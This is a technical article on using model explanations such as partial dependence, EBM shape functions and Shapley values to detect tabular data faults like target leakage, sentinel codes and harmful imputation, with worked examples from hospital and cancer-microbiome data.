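# Using model explanations to find data faults before deployment

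## Data faults and the explanation methods that can show them

A machine-learning model for tabular data learns from rows that each describe one case, such as a patient or a loan. The columns, or features, hold recorded information about the case, and one further column, the target or label, holds the outcome that the model should predict. Developers usually hold back some of the rows, fit the model to the rest, and treat its accuracy on the held-out rows as an estimate of its accuracy in use. The estimate fails when the held-out rows contain the same errors as the training rows. If a hospital stores every missing pulse as zero, the zeros appear in both sets of rows, and a model that relies on them scores well on both. Explanation methods provide a different kind of check by showing how a fitted model's output depends on each feature, so that someone who knows the subject can spot a dependence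 that makes no sense and look for its source in the data.

In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that microbial DNA in a tumour reveals the type of cancer. They had analysed 17,625 samples covering 33 types, and most of their models were 95 to 100% accurate. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious because many of the models relied on organisms that nobody had ever reported in humans, some of them known only from oceans, plants or extreme environments. They traced the problem to the normalisation step, a rescaling meant to remove differences between batches of samples. For one virus genus, *Hepandensovirus*, all 79 samples of an adrenal cancer had a raw count of zero, yet normalisation gave 71 of them the value 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. The rescaling had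 added information about the cancer type to the data, and since every sample went through it, any test set taken from the table had the same fault.

Gihawi and colleagues then assembled 12,803 tumour samples and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with their normalised values, and reran the original code. Although these data contained no information about microbes, the classifiers reached a median sensitivity of 0.94, meaning they typically found 94% of the tumours of the type in question. The raw counts were also badly wrong, mostly because human DNA had been counted as bacterial. *Nature* retracted the original paper on 26 June 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024).

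### The faults

Target leakage is training on information about the outcome that will not be legitimately available when the model makes its prediction. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, traces this definition to Kaufman and colleagues. In the guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), leakage depends on the prediction time, the target population and the intended use, so a column can be legitimate in one application and leak in another. For example, a model can legitimately use a list of discharge medicines to predict readmission, but the list is a leak if the model predicts survival when the patient arrives. AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector*, give the example of a model that predicts yearly salary from features that include monthly salary. Ghani, Walsh and Wang, in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, list a less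 obvious form, in which an event reaches the database a month after it happens, so the training table contains it but the live system does not.

Contamination between training and test rows means the two sets are not independent. The simplest case is a row that appears in both sets. Oversampling, which adds rows of a rare class to balance the data, has the same effect when developers do it before splitting. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes how synthetic rows added this way end up as close neighbours of real rows in the other set. Preprocessing fitted on all the data, such as computing a column's mean from training and test rows together, is a milder form of contamination.

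Other faults arise when people record or clean the data. A sentinel value is a number such as 0, -1 or 999 that stands for "missing" or "not applicable", and a model may treat it as a real measurement. Imputation fills in a missing value, for example with the feature's mean. It goes wrong when the missing cases differ from the recorded ones. This is common in medicine, because clinicians skip tests on patients who seem well. Duplicated categories are several labels for one thing, such as "NY" and "New York", so the model estimates a separate effect for each label from fewer rows. Redundant features carry the same information in different columns, such as height in centimetres and height in inches. They are not necessarily errors, but a model can divide its reliance between them arbitrarily.

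A spurious cue is a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but has no dependable link to the task, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. A proxy variable carries information about another attribute, such as sex or race, so a model can use that attribute indirectly. Every entry in a proxy's column may be correct, because the fault is the information the column carries about the other attribute.

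### Profiles and partial dependence on three rows

Write $\hat f$ for the fitted model, $n$ for the number of rows, and $x_C^{(i)}$ for the values in row $i$ of every feature except the one under study. The individual profile of row $i$ is

$$\hat f^{(i)}(v) = \hat f\left(v,\; x_C^{(i)}\right)$$

where $v$ is a value that the analyst puts in place of the row's own. Partial dependence is the average of these profiles:

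$$\mathrm{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\left(v,\; x_C^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose a bank's model predicts the probability that a borrower will default from the number of late payments $L$, whether the customer is new ($N$ = 1 or 0), and whether the customer has other debts ($D$ = 1 or 0):

$$\hat f = 0.10 + 0.10L + 0.30N - 0.15LN + 0.10D$$

To draw the profiles for late payments, set $L$ to 0, 1 and 2 in each row and leave $N$ and $D$ alone.

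| Row | Actual values | Output at L = 0 | Output at L = 1 | Output at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L = 1, N = 0, D = 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | L = 0, N = 1, D = 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C | L = 2, N = 1, D = 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Partial dependence | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The average curve is flat, as if late payments made no difference, but no single row has a flat curve. For new customers, the predicted risk falls with each late payment, which no lender would expect. An analyst who saw only the average would have no reason to check how the bank records payments for new accounts. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014), which introduced these individual curves, shows the same problem with 1,000 simulated rows. One feature's effect had a slope of +5 or -5 depending on the sign of another feature, and the partial dependence plot was nearly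 flat.

For a categorical feature, the calculation puts every row into one category at a time and averages the predictions, giving one number per category. Both kinds of curve can also involve impossible rows when features correlate. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a person two metres tall who weighs under 50 kg.

### Additive models, permutation importance and Shapley values

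Some models need no averaging because their form keeps the features apart. A generalised additive model is

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $g$ is a link function (for a yes/no outcome it converts a probability to log-odds), $\beta_0$ is a constant, $p$ is the number of features, and $f_j$ is the shape function of feature $x_j$. On the scale of $g$, all rows have profiles of the same shape at different heights, so a plot of $f_j$ shows exactly what the model does with that feature. The bank's model above is not additive because it has a term that multiplies $L$ by $N$. Older additive models used smooth curves. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which build each shape function from many small decision trees. This lets an EBM's curve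 jump at a single value, which is useful when that value is a disguised code for "missing". EBMs may also include a few terms for pairs of features, which analysts plot as heat maps.

Permutation importance measures how much the model's score depends on a feature. The analyst shuffles the feature's column, which breaks its link with the outcome, and scores the model again:

$$I_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

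$I_j$ is the importance of feature $j$, $s$ is the score on the intact data, $K$ is the number of shuffles, and $s_{k,j}$ is the score after the $k$-th shuffle of column $j$. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, includes a model of diabetes progression with an R² of 0.356 on held-out patients, where 1 is perfect. Shuffling body mass index lowers the score by 0.176. The page recommends using held-out rows to measure importance, since a feature that matters only on the training rows may cause overfitting.

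Shapley values divide one prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they measure how much each player contributed to a joint result.

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the share of feature $j$, $F$ is the set of all features and $d$ is their number. $S$ is any group of features without $j$, $|S|$ is its size, and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from the case being explained and the others take values from elsewhere in the data. The bracket is the change in average output when feature $j$ joins the group, and the fraction weights the groups so that every order of joining counts equally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built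 the SHAP methods on this formula. They showed that it is the only additive division that meets three conditions, one of which is that the shares plus the average prediction equal the prediction.

For borrower C, with the three rows as the data, the shares are -0.025 for late payments, +0.025 for being a new customer and +0.067 for other debts. These shares plus the average prediction of 0.333 equal 0.400, the model's output for C. Two late payments have lowered the predicted risk, the same oddity that the profile showed. The shares depend on how one replaces the features outside $S$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares drawing the replacements from all rows, as here, with drawing them only from rows that match on $S$. The two methods can disagree when features correlate.

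LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complex model's behaviour near one case. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how strongly a small change to that pixel would alter the model's output.

### From an odd curve to a faulty column

The steps for finding a fault are the same whichever method produces the explanation. In their study of healthcare data, Chen and colleagues used an EBM to predict death from pneumonia, with heart rate as one of its features.

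1. Write down the expected behaviour. Risk should be lowest at a normal heart rate and rise on either side. It helps to do this before looking, because almost any curve seems reasonable to someone who has already seen it.
2. Plot the actual behaviour, with a histogram or tick marks to show where the data lie. The curve rose at very low and very high heart rates, as it should. But it also added 0.22 to the risk score across the whole range from 38 to 125, and it had its lowest value, -0.04, at a heart rate of zero.
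3. Find the rows behind the discrepancy. No patient in the data had a heart rate between 38 and 125, and 91% had a zero.
4. Check how people recorded those rows. The zeros stood for missing values, and the values were missing because these patients' heart rates were normal. The model had joined up the dangerous extremes across a range where it had no data.
5. Correct the data and refit. The best remedy is to recover the true heart rates. Where nobody can, an EBM allows a shortcut: Chen and colleagues edited the curve so that the range from 38 to 125 received about the same risk as zero. Refitting after spreading the missing values evenly over that range would, they say, give a similar curve.

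Held-out accuracy could not have exposed this fault because the test data also recorded normal heart rates as zero. The model stays accurate as long as the hospital keeps storing them that way, but it becomes dangerous when a new system starts sending the real values. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. Sometimes a discrepancy arises because the expectation was wrong and the records are right, so the data need no correction.

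### Faults that leave a trace and faults that do not

An explanation describes the fitted model, so it can show a data fault only if the fault changes the model in a way that looks wrong to an informed reader.

| Fault | Usual trace in an explanation |
|---|---|
| Target leakage | One feature, or a few, with implausibly high importance |
| Sentinel value | A jump or dip at the code itself, such as 0 or 999 |
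| Bad imputation | A spike or dip at the filled-in value, such as the mean |
| Duplicated categories | Separate effects for labels that mean the same thing |
| Redundant features | Importance split between the columns, or low for all of them |
| Spurious cue | High attribution on something irrelevant to the task |
| Proxy variable | An effect with no plausible direct route to the outcome |
| Copied rows across the split | Usually none |
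| Preprocessing fitted on all the data | Usually none |

Copied rows distort the test score far more than the model. A patient who appears on both sides of the train-test split still has a correct heart rate and outcome, so the model's curves come out much as they would have without the copy. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) tested this on brain scans in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, comparing the coefficients of leaky models with those of a clean one. When they repeated 20% of the subjects, test performance rose markedly, but the coefficients still had a median correlation of 0.74 to 0.93 with the clean model's, depending on the dataset and the outcome.

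Selecting features on all the data changed the coefficients much more, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.72. Even a change this large is little help in practice, because a developer with a leaky model has no clean one to compare it with. Leaving out the adjustment for covariates, which involves no leakage, changed the coefficients about as much (0.31 to 0.84), so a shift in coefficients is not specific to leakage.

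Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) show in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* that such a model can score well even on pure noise. They generated 200 rows with 10,000 random features and random labels, picked the 25 features most associated with the labels, and only then split the data. The model scored 0.76 on the test rows, where guessing gives 0.5. An importance ranking for this model would list 25 columns that do track the label in those 200 rows. In the cancer study, the fault was visible because the columns had names, and a biologist could see that deep-sea microbes do not belong in a tumour. The same fault could have gone unnoticed if the columns had been anonymous or the top-ranked microbes plausible. Not every leak of this kind matters equally. Sharma and Roth (2026) found in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that scaling on all the data barely changes the score.

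### Checks of the code and the split

Developers have to look for these faults in the program that prepared the data. Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that reads the code without running it and follows each dataset from loading to scoring. Operations that process each row separately are harmless, but those that combine rows, such as taking a mean or selecting features, can carry information from test rows into training rows. Operations that duplicate rows can put copies in both the training and test sets. The tool looks for three patterns: overlap (test rows used in training), preprocessing leakage, and multi-test leakage, where developers choose between models using the same test set on which they report results. It was 92.9% accurate on notebooks checked by hand, and it flagged leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks.

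AlOmar and colleagues built LeakageDetector, a plugin for the PyCharm code editor, on this analysis. It highlights the lines that cause leakage and offers a quick fix, such as moving the split above the feature selection. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to Jupyter notebooks in the VS Code editor. Some of the fixes are incomplete. When a test set has been used too often, for example, the plugin inserts a placeholder for loading a new one, and the developer still has to find the data. Both teams rely on the detection accuracy figures from Yang and colleagues and did not measure accuracy again.

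A newer tool uses a small language model to answer questions about the code. Samsonau (2026) reports in *scicode-lint* that the tool found every case of preprocessing leakage in the hand-labelled notebooks, but about a third of its warnings were false. It missed all the overlap leakage, so the older analysis is better for copied rows.

No code checker of this sort can determine what a column means. Yang and colleagues leave out target leakage for that reason, and AlOmar and colleagues say that the monthly-salary column needs human judgement. An importance plot would rank that column first, so the two kinds of check find different faults.

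Neither explanation method reveals that a split has ignored time or groups. Roth found that random cross-validation, which repeatedly shuffles the rows into training and test sets, hides this problem because the shuffling destroys the order that would reveal it. The developer has to choose a split that matches how the model will be used. If it will be used on next year's patients, the test rows should come from a later period than the training rows, and all of a patient's records should be in the same set. Exact copies are easier to find, since a few lines of code can compare every test row with the training rows.

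## Miscoded and filled-in values in effect curves

Unlike copied rows, a sentinel value or a filled-in mean changes the fitted model at a known place on one feature's axis, because it puts many unlike rows at a single point. Suppose a hospital has measured some feature in 400 of its 1,000 patients, and 20% of those 400 die. It did not measure the other 600 because they seemed well, and only 5% of them die. An analyst then gives all 600 the mean of the measured values. If four measured patients also lie at the mean, with the same 20% risk, the death rate at that point is

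$$r = \frac{n_o r_o + n_m r_m}{n_o + n_m} = \frac{4 \times 0.20 + 600 \times 0.05}{604} \approx 0.051$$

where $n_o$ and $r_o$ are the number and death rate of the measured patients at that point, and $n_m$ and $r_m$ are the same quantities for the patients with missing values.

The patients on either side of the mean were all measured, and their risk is near 20%. A tree-based model can split the axis just below and just above the mean, so its curve drops to about 5% and climbs straight back. The dip would be shallower with fewer filled-in rows (four would give a rate of 12.5%) and would disappear if measured and filled-in patients had the same death rate. A code such as 0 or 999 has the same effect at the end of the axis. Flat stretches appear where there are no rows, because a tree has nothing to separate there and gives a single output for the whole gap.

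### Models that hide the fault

A straight line cannot follow a dip at one point. When ordinary least squares fits a line to one feature, the slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the feature and outcome in row $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their means. A row filled with the mean has $x_i = \bar{x}$, so it adds nothing to the top or the bottom of the fraction, and the slope comes out exactly as if the analyst had deleted the row. Only the height of the line changes. In the hospital example, the prediction at the mean falls from 20% to 11%, the average for all 1,000 patients. That is too low for the measured patients and too high for the others, and nothing in the plot suggests that there are two groups.

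A sentinel value at the end of the axis tilts the line instead. Suppose half the patients have a heart rate stored as zero and a death rate of 5%. The rest are split equally between heart rates of 100, 120 and 140, with death rates of 10, 20 and 30%. Including the zeros reduces the fitted slope from 0.50 to 0.14 percentage points per beat. Most readers would accept this gentle upward slope.

Smooth curves spread a dip over neighbouring values until it looks like ordinary variation. Chen and colleagues note that linear models and smooth splines would remove some of the small spikes that imputation causes, whereas random forests, boosted trees and EBMs tend to learn them. Smoothing helps the few patients whose values fall on a spike, but it also removes the evidence that something is wrong with the column, so the choice of additive model matters. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable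 and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared many algorithms for fitting additive models on real and simulated data. They found that models using only a few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly, and they judged tree-based versions the most trustworthy overall.

The way an analyst draws the plot can also hide a spike. Programs that compute partial dependence evaluate the model at a limited set of points, and a spike one value wide can fall between two of them. Cutting off the extremes of the axis may also remove a code such as 999. It is safer to add the mean, the median and any suspicious codes to the list of points.

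### Two faults in hospital data

In the pneumonia model, heart rate contributed -0.04 at zero, the code for a missing value, and +0.22 across the empty normal range. These contributions are on the log-odds scale, so the gap converts to an odds ratio:

$$e^{0.22 - (-0.04)} = e^{0.26} \approx 1.30$$

A patient with a normal heart rate would have 30% higher predicted odds of death if someone entered the reading than if the field stayed at zero. Entering the reading would raise a predicted risk of 10% to 12.6%.

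An analyst who checked only the value at zero would see a near-average risk, because an EBM centres each shape function so that its average over all patients is zero, and 91% of patients are stored as zero. Those patients have a contribution of -0.04, so the remaining 9% must average about +0.40. The analyst could spot the fault by noticing that normal heart rates have a higher risk than the zero code. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make the same mistake, since most models interpolate between the regions where they have data. A possible exception is a Bayesian model with a strong prior, which might pull the prediction in the gap back towards a lower baseline.

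Editing the curve works here because the two groups lie at different places on the axis. An analyst can lower the curve between 38 and 125 without changing the prediction for zero or for the dangerous extremes. The held-out rows also have no heart rates in that range, so the edit changes none of their predictions. The analyst therefore cannot use the test score to confirm that the edit is right, and has to justify it with medical knowledge.

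The second case concerns intensive-care patients in MIMIC-II, a public hospital database. One feature is the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. According to Chen and colleagues, a low ratio indicates impaired lungs and a ratio around 1,000 or higher indicates good ones. Their EBM's predicted risk of death fell as the ratio rose, as it should, but it also dropped suddenly at about 323.

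Clinicians can pinch a patient's fingertip and watch how quickly the colour returns. If it returns quickly, they assume the patient's oxygen is adequate and do not measure the P/F ratio. As a result, 60% of patients had no recorded ratio, and most of them had healthy lungs. Someone had filled in every missing value with the mean of the recorded ratios, 323.6. The model therefore learned that patients at 323.6 were about as safe as those above 1,000, which was correct for most of the rows at that value.

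The filled-in values barely reduce the model's accuracy, because the model gives a suitably low risk to the 60% of patients who have them. But the few patients whose measured ratio is about 323 have impaired lungs, and the model gives them the risk of a healthy person. Editing the curve can't correct their risk without also changing it for the patients with filled-in values, because a shape function has only one value at each point on the axis. Raising the curve at 323.6 would correct the predictions for the measured patients but make them too high for the much larger group with filled-in values.

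To fix the problem, an analyst has to give the missing ratios a separate code, such as -1, and refit the model. If nobody recorded which ratios were missing, the analyst may still be able to find them by looking for rows whose ratio equals the mean to every decimal place, since few real measurements will. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, recommends avoiding the problem from the start by training the first EBM with unique codes for missing values and no imputation.

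### An automatic search for spikes

Looking at every curve takes time, and a small spike is easy to miss, so Chen and colleagues wrote a detector for harmful mean imputation. Filling in missing values with the mean doesn't change the mean, so the detector can check the curve there even if nobody documented the imputation. The same holds for the median.

1. Fit an EBM to the filled-in data. Each shape function is a row of bins, and each bin has one score.
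2. For every bin except the first and last of each curve, calculate the second-order difference, which measures how sharply the curve bends there:

$$f''_k \approx \frac{\dfrac{f_{k+1}-f_k}{(h_{k+1}+h_k)/2} - \dfrac{f_k-f_{k-1}}{(h_k+h_{k-1})/2}}{h_k + h_{k+1}/2 + h_{k-1}/2}$$

Here $f_k$ is the score of bin $k$ and $h_k$ is its width. The numerator is the slope on the right of the bin minus the slope on the left.

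3. Run Isolation Forest on these differences. This algorithm cuts the range of values at random places and gives a high anomaly score to any value that a few cuts are enough to separate from the rest.
4. Set the threshold so that about 5% of all bins count as outliers.
5. Find the bin that contains each feature's mean. If that bin is an outlier, flag the imputation as potentially harmful.

For example, if three neighbouring bins, each 10 units wide, have scores of 0.30, -0.50 and 0.25, the slopes between them are -0.08 and +0.075, so the second-order difference is 0.155/20, or 0.00775. If the middle score were 0.28, the second-order difference would be -0.00005, which is 155 times smaller in size.

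The detector flagged four of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II, all of which had missing values. The four included the P/F ratio and heart rate, whose spike was too small for the researchers to have noticed by eye. Systolic blood pressure had no large spike at its mean, so they considered that imputation harmless. If the bins containing the means were no more unusual than the others, a 5% threshold would flag fewer than one of the 13 features on average, so four is more than chance would suggest. But Chen and colleagues had no independent list of harmful imputations to compare with the flags, so the detector's error rate is unknown.

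Because the threshold is fixed, the detector also marks about 5% of bins as outliers in any dataset, however clean. The result also depends on the feature's units, because the formula divides by the bin width twice. Recording a length in metres instead of centimetres multiplies the result by 10,000. A developer who pools bins from several features should first put the features on a common scale.

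### Jumps with other causes

A spike or jump is a reason to check the records, but it may be a real effect. Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. For example, doctors may treat patients differently once a reading passes a round threshold, which changes the outcome there even though every value is correct.

Missing values are also only one part of a longer catalogue of faults that EBM curves can expose. Zhi Chen, Sarah Tan and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Using Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) to Detect Common Flaws in Data*, and Zhi Chen (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning System via Model Interpretability*, made it a chapter of a doctoral thesis. The catalogue covers five kinds of flaw:

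- missing values, including those that clinicians assumed to be normal and those that analysts filled in
- confounding and treatments that the data do not record
- data drift, with the effect of AIDS on deaths in intensive care as the example
- bias, with a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend
- outliers, with a model of house prices

A few extreme houses can bend the end of a curve in a way that resembles the effect of a sentinel value. Fitting the model to another year's data, which Caruana recommends as routine, can help tell the two causes apart. A coding error will often disappear when the recording system changes, while a real effect should remain.

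### Why the values are missing

Whether imputation does harm depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations. Values are missing completely at random if every row has the same chance of lacking one, as when a clerk loses a random stack of forms. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on information in the other columns, such as age. They are missing not at random if the chance also depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. The P/F ratios are probably missing not at random, because clinicians skipped the test when they expected a good result.

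Chen and colleagues use an EBM to test whether values are missing completely at random. The analyst gives the missing values a code outside the feature's real range, such as -5 for bilirubin (a substance that liver tests measure), and fits the model. The shape function is then a sum over bins:

$$f_j(x_j) = \sum_k \theta_{j,k}\, \mathbf{1}\{b_{j,k} < x_j \le b_{j,k+1}\}$$

where $\theta_{j,k}$ is the score of bin $k$, the $b$ values are the edges of the bins, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for rows inside the bin and 0 for the rest. Written this way, the EBM is a logistic regression on bins, so the usual test for a regression coefficient applies. If the values are missing completely at random, the rows without them are a random sample of all rows, and the expected score for their bin is the population average, zero. The test divides the estimated score by its standard error:

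$$z = \frac{\hat\theta_{j,k}}{SE(\hat\theta_{j,k})}$$

A score of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10 gives $z = 3$ and a p-value of about 0.003, so the analyst would reject the hypothesis that the gaps are random. The test rejected this hypothesis for bilirubin.

To measure the error rates, the researchers filled in the missing values in MIMIC-II and then deleted patients' ages in two ways. For each share of ages deleted, they made 200 datasets in which every patient's age was equally likely to be deleted. In the other datasets, the chance of deletion depended on the patient's other features. They compared their test with Little's test, the standard statistical method. The table gives the share of datasets in which each test rejected the hypothesis that ages were "missing completely at random".

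| Share of ages deleted | Random deletion: Little's test | Random deletion: EBM test | Patterned deletion: Little's test | Patterned deletion: EBM test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 89.0% |

The figures support a less favourable view of the EBM test than that of Chen and colleagues, who conclude that it is more reliable when many values are missing. A test at the 5% level should wrongly reject about 5% of the random datasets, and with 200 datasets the observed share could easily lie between 2 and 8%. Little's test stays within that range throughout, but the EBM test rejects too rarely at the two higher levels. The EBM test also misses about a tenth of the patterned deletions, all of which Little's test finds. Because it checks only whether missing values are linked to the outcome, it can miss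 a regular pattern that is unrelated to who dies.

Unlike Little's test, the EBM gives the direction and size of the difference for each code. This was useful in US records of births and infant deaths, where the father's education had two codes for "unknown". Risk was slightly above average when the father had declined to answer, and slightly below average when the area still used an older birth certificate without the question. A single code for "missing" would have mixed the two. The older certificate accounted for 10% of records in 2013 and was going out of use, so a model trained on that year's records would later be used on a different mixture.

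A second method is to predict which values are missing. The analyst marks each row 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present, then trains an EBM to predict the mark from all the other columns, including the outcome. In MIMIC-II the AUROC was above 0.84 for seven of the nine features with gaps, and about 0.98 or higher for sodium and urea. The curves showed why the gaps were so predictable. Having a bilirubin result contributed -0.4 to the log-odds that sodium was missing, whatever the bilirubin value. Not having one contributed +0.93 on average, which makes the odds about 3.8 times as high. The larger panel of blood tests includes both substances, so anyone with a bilirubin result also has a sodium result. Urea was more often missing in patients with a normal temperature, which suggests that doctors saw less need for a blood test.

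A model's high accuracy in predicting which values are missing does not show whether they are missing at random or not at random. Chen and colleagues simulated both situations using a curved relationship, with 30% of ages missing, and the EBM was 94.6% accurate in one and 94.9% in the other. Telling the two apart depends on knowing how people collected the data, and many developers have little experience with the distinction. In *Assessing human decisions in tabular machine learning model creation*, Wanyi Chen (2026) found that most participants were unfamiliar with the mechanisms of missing data. She built a prototype that identifies the possible mechanisms and recommends a treatment, and in a controlled study it significantly reduced the likelihood of risky assumptions.

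### Filling in values with a model

More advanced imputation estimates each missing value from the other columns. MissForest first fills every gap with the column's mean or most common category. It then trains a random forest to predict each incomplete column from the others, replaces the initial guesses with the predictions, and repeats until the values stop changing much. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the rows most similar to the incomplete one and fills the gap with their average.

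Chen and colleagues found that these methods could make the P/F problem worse, even though they do not fill in the same value for everyone. The true values of the missing ratios were probably near 1,000, but both methods filled in much lower numbers, probably because they learn from patients whose ratio was measured, and those patients had given a doctor cause for concern. Healthy patients were therefore mixed in with sick ones, which lowered the predicted risk over the whole range from 0 to 800, whereas mean imputation had distorted the curve at only one point.

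This fault is also harder to see than a dip at 323, because a curve that is somewhat too low across most of its length still has a sensible shape, and the spike detector has no particular bin to inspect. For urea, the two methods left many small spikes that could affect patients whose values fell on them.

Earlier results in favour of MissForest do not contradict this. As Chen and colleagues note, Waljee and colleagues found in 2013 that MissForest had the lowest error of four methods on medical data, but they had deleted the values completely at random. An imputer can do well under that condition and fail when values are missing because doctors chose whom to test.

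Chen and colleagues propose a plot that separates filled-in values from recorded ones. Before fitting the EBM, the analyst adds a large constant, such as the feature's maximum plus one, to every filled-in value so that the two groups don't overlap. After fitting, the analyst subtracts the constant and draws both curves on the original axis. If the curves coincide, the imputation has done little harm. For the P/F ratio, the curve for values filled in by MissForest lay far below the one for recorded values.

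Comparing imputers by accuracy alone will not reveal such differences. *The Impact of Missing Data Imputation on Model Performance and Explainability* (2024) compared seven imputation methods on three datasets with 10, 50 and 70% of values missing. The best method for accurate predictions was not the best for explanations or for recovering the missing values. The paper recommends choosing the imputer and the classifier together and deciding beforehand which of these goals matters most.

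### Additive models with terms for missing values

A separate code solves the P/F problem because it gives the missing group its own score. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, build this into the model itself, which they call M-GAM. The shape function of feature $j$ becomes

$$h_j(x_j) = f_j(x_j) + \sum_{m=1}^{c} \beta_{j,m}\, \mathbf{1}\{x_j \text{ is missing for reason } m\}$$

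where $f_j$ applies to recorded values, $c$ is the number of known reasons for a gap, and $\beta_{j,m}$ is the contribution of reason $m$. The two codes for the father's education would each have their own $\beta$. M-GAM can also adjust the curve of one feature when another is missing. If a patient has no P/F ratio, for example, the model may rely more heavily on breathing rate. The analyst can still read the result as a set of separate curves, whereas an imputed value is itself a function of several other columns and ties their effects together.

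With $d$ features, indicators and adjustments raise the number of terms to $d(d-1) + 2d$, which is 420 for 20 features, even before the model divides each feature into bins. M-GAM therefore penalises every non-zero coefficient, so that most terms drop out. When the researchers removed extra values from real datasets, M-GAM was substantially more accurate than models that impute first. When the only missing values were those already in the data, its accuracy was about the same, so the main benefit there was a simpler model.

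McTavish and colleagues also prove that even perfect imputation can lose information. Suppose that nurses skip the heart-rate reading for patients who look well, and that among patients with a true rate of 80, 10% of those with a reading die but only 2% of those without one. Filling in the correct value of 80 gives both groups the same heart rate and removes the information in the nurses' decision to skip the reading. A model that is also given an indicator for missing readings can still tell the groups apart.

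Using this information carries two risks. If the hospital starts to measure everyone, the indicator stops working. And if the gap arises after the outcome, the indicator causes target leakage. For example, a test at discharge is missing for every patient who died in hospital, so an indicator for that test would reveal the outcome.

### Frequency rules and what a curve adds

Many sentinel and filled-in values occur so often that they can be detected without a model. *The Data Linter* (Hynes and Sculley, 2017) introduced a tool that automatically inspects a dataset for potential problems and suggests changes to suit the type of model. *Data Smells* (2022) lists 36 signs of suspicious data and reports a first automated search for them in more than 240 real datasets.

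DataRobot's *Data quality checks*, the documentation of a commercial platform that builds models automatically, gives exact rules. The platform treats a value as a disguised missing value if it lies far outside the usual range, occurs unusually often, and matches one of these patterns:

- two or more identical digits, such as 99 or 9999
- a 1 followed by two or more zeros
- -1, 97 or 98

A separate check flags zero if it occurs unusually often. For suspicious values inside the normal range, which the documentation calls inliers, the frequency must stand out from that of other values and also satisfy

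$$\text{frequency} > 50 \times \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of rows with a value and $U$ is the number of distinct values. Dividing both sides by $N$ shows that the value's share of rows must exceed $50/U$. In a column with 1,000 distinct values, a share above 5% is enough. With 100 distinct values it takes more than half the rows, and with 50 or fewer the rule can never apply.

These rules would probably have caught both hospital faults. Zeros made up 91% of the heart rates, which is clearly too many. The filled-in P/F ratios made up 60% of their column, so the inlier rule would flag them if the column had at least 84 distinct values. The rules would miss the two codes for the father's education, because neither 9 nor 10 matches a pattern and the column has too few distinct values for the inlier rule.

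A rule that flags frequent values cannot determine what those values mean. As DataRobot notes, zero sales may mean that nobody wanted a product or that the shop had none in stock. The effect curve helps by showing whether the model treats rows with that value differently from rows with neighbouring values, and in which direction. Missing values had been replaced with means in both the P/F ratio and blood pressure columns, but only the P/F curve had a large dip, and its direction suggested that the filled-in rows were healthy patients whom nobody had tested. Frequency alone would not have shown the analyst which column to investigate first.

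The rules can run before anyone has trained a model, and they work equally well if the final model is a neural network with no readable curves. They can also find a code that has no effect on the present outcome but would cause errors in a model of a different outcome. Reading attributions for a few rows is a poor substitute for either method. For a fault planted at age 38, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) found too little signal in sets of ten data points or fewer.

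Replacing a disguised missing value that a rule has found can create a new fault. DataRobot fills it in with the median, much as someone had filled in missing P/F ratios with their mean, but also adds a column that marks the affected rows. A model can then give those rows their own risk without changing its estimate for patients whose measured value is the median. DataRobot does this only for linear models and neural networks, where it has reduced errors. For tree-based models, it reports the problem and leaves the values unchanged.

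Both kinds of check can miss values filled in by MissForest or nearest neighbours. These values are spread along the axis, so no single number occurs too often, and the resulting curve may look plausible. The plot with two separate curves can reveal the damage, but only if the developer recorded which values were missing before filling them in.

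## Implausible effects and what individual profiles add

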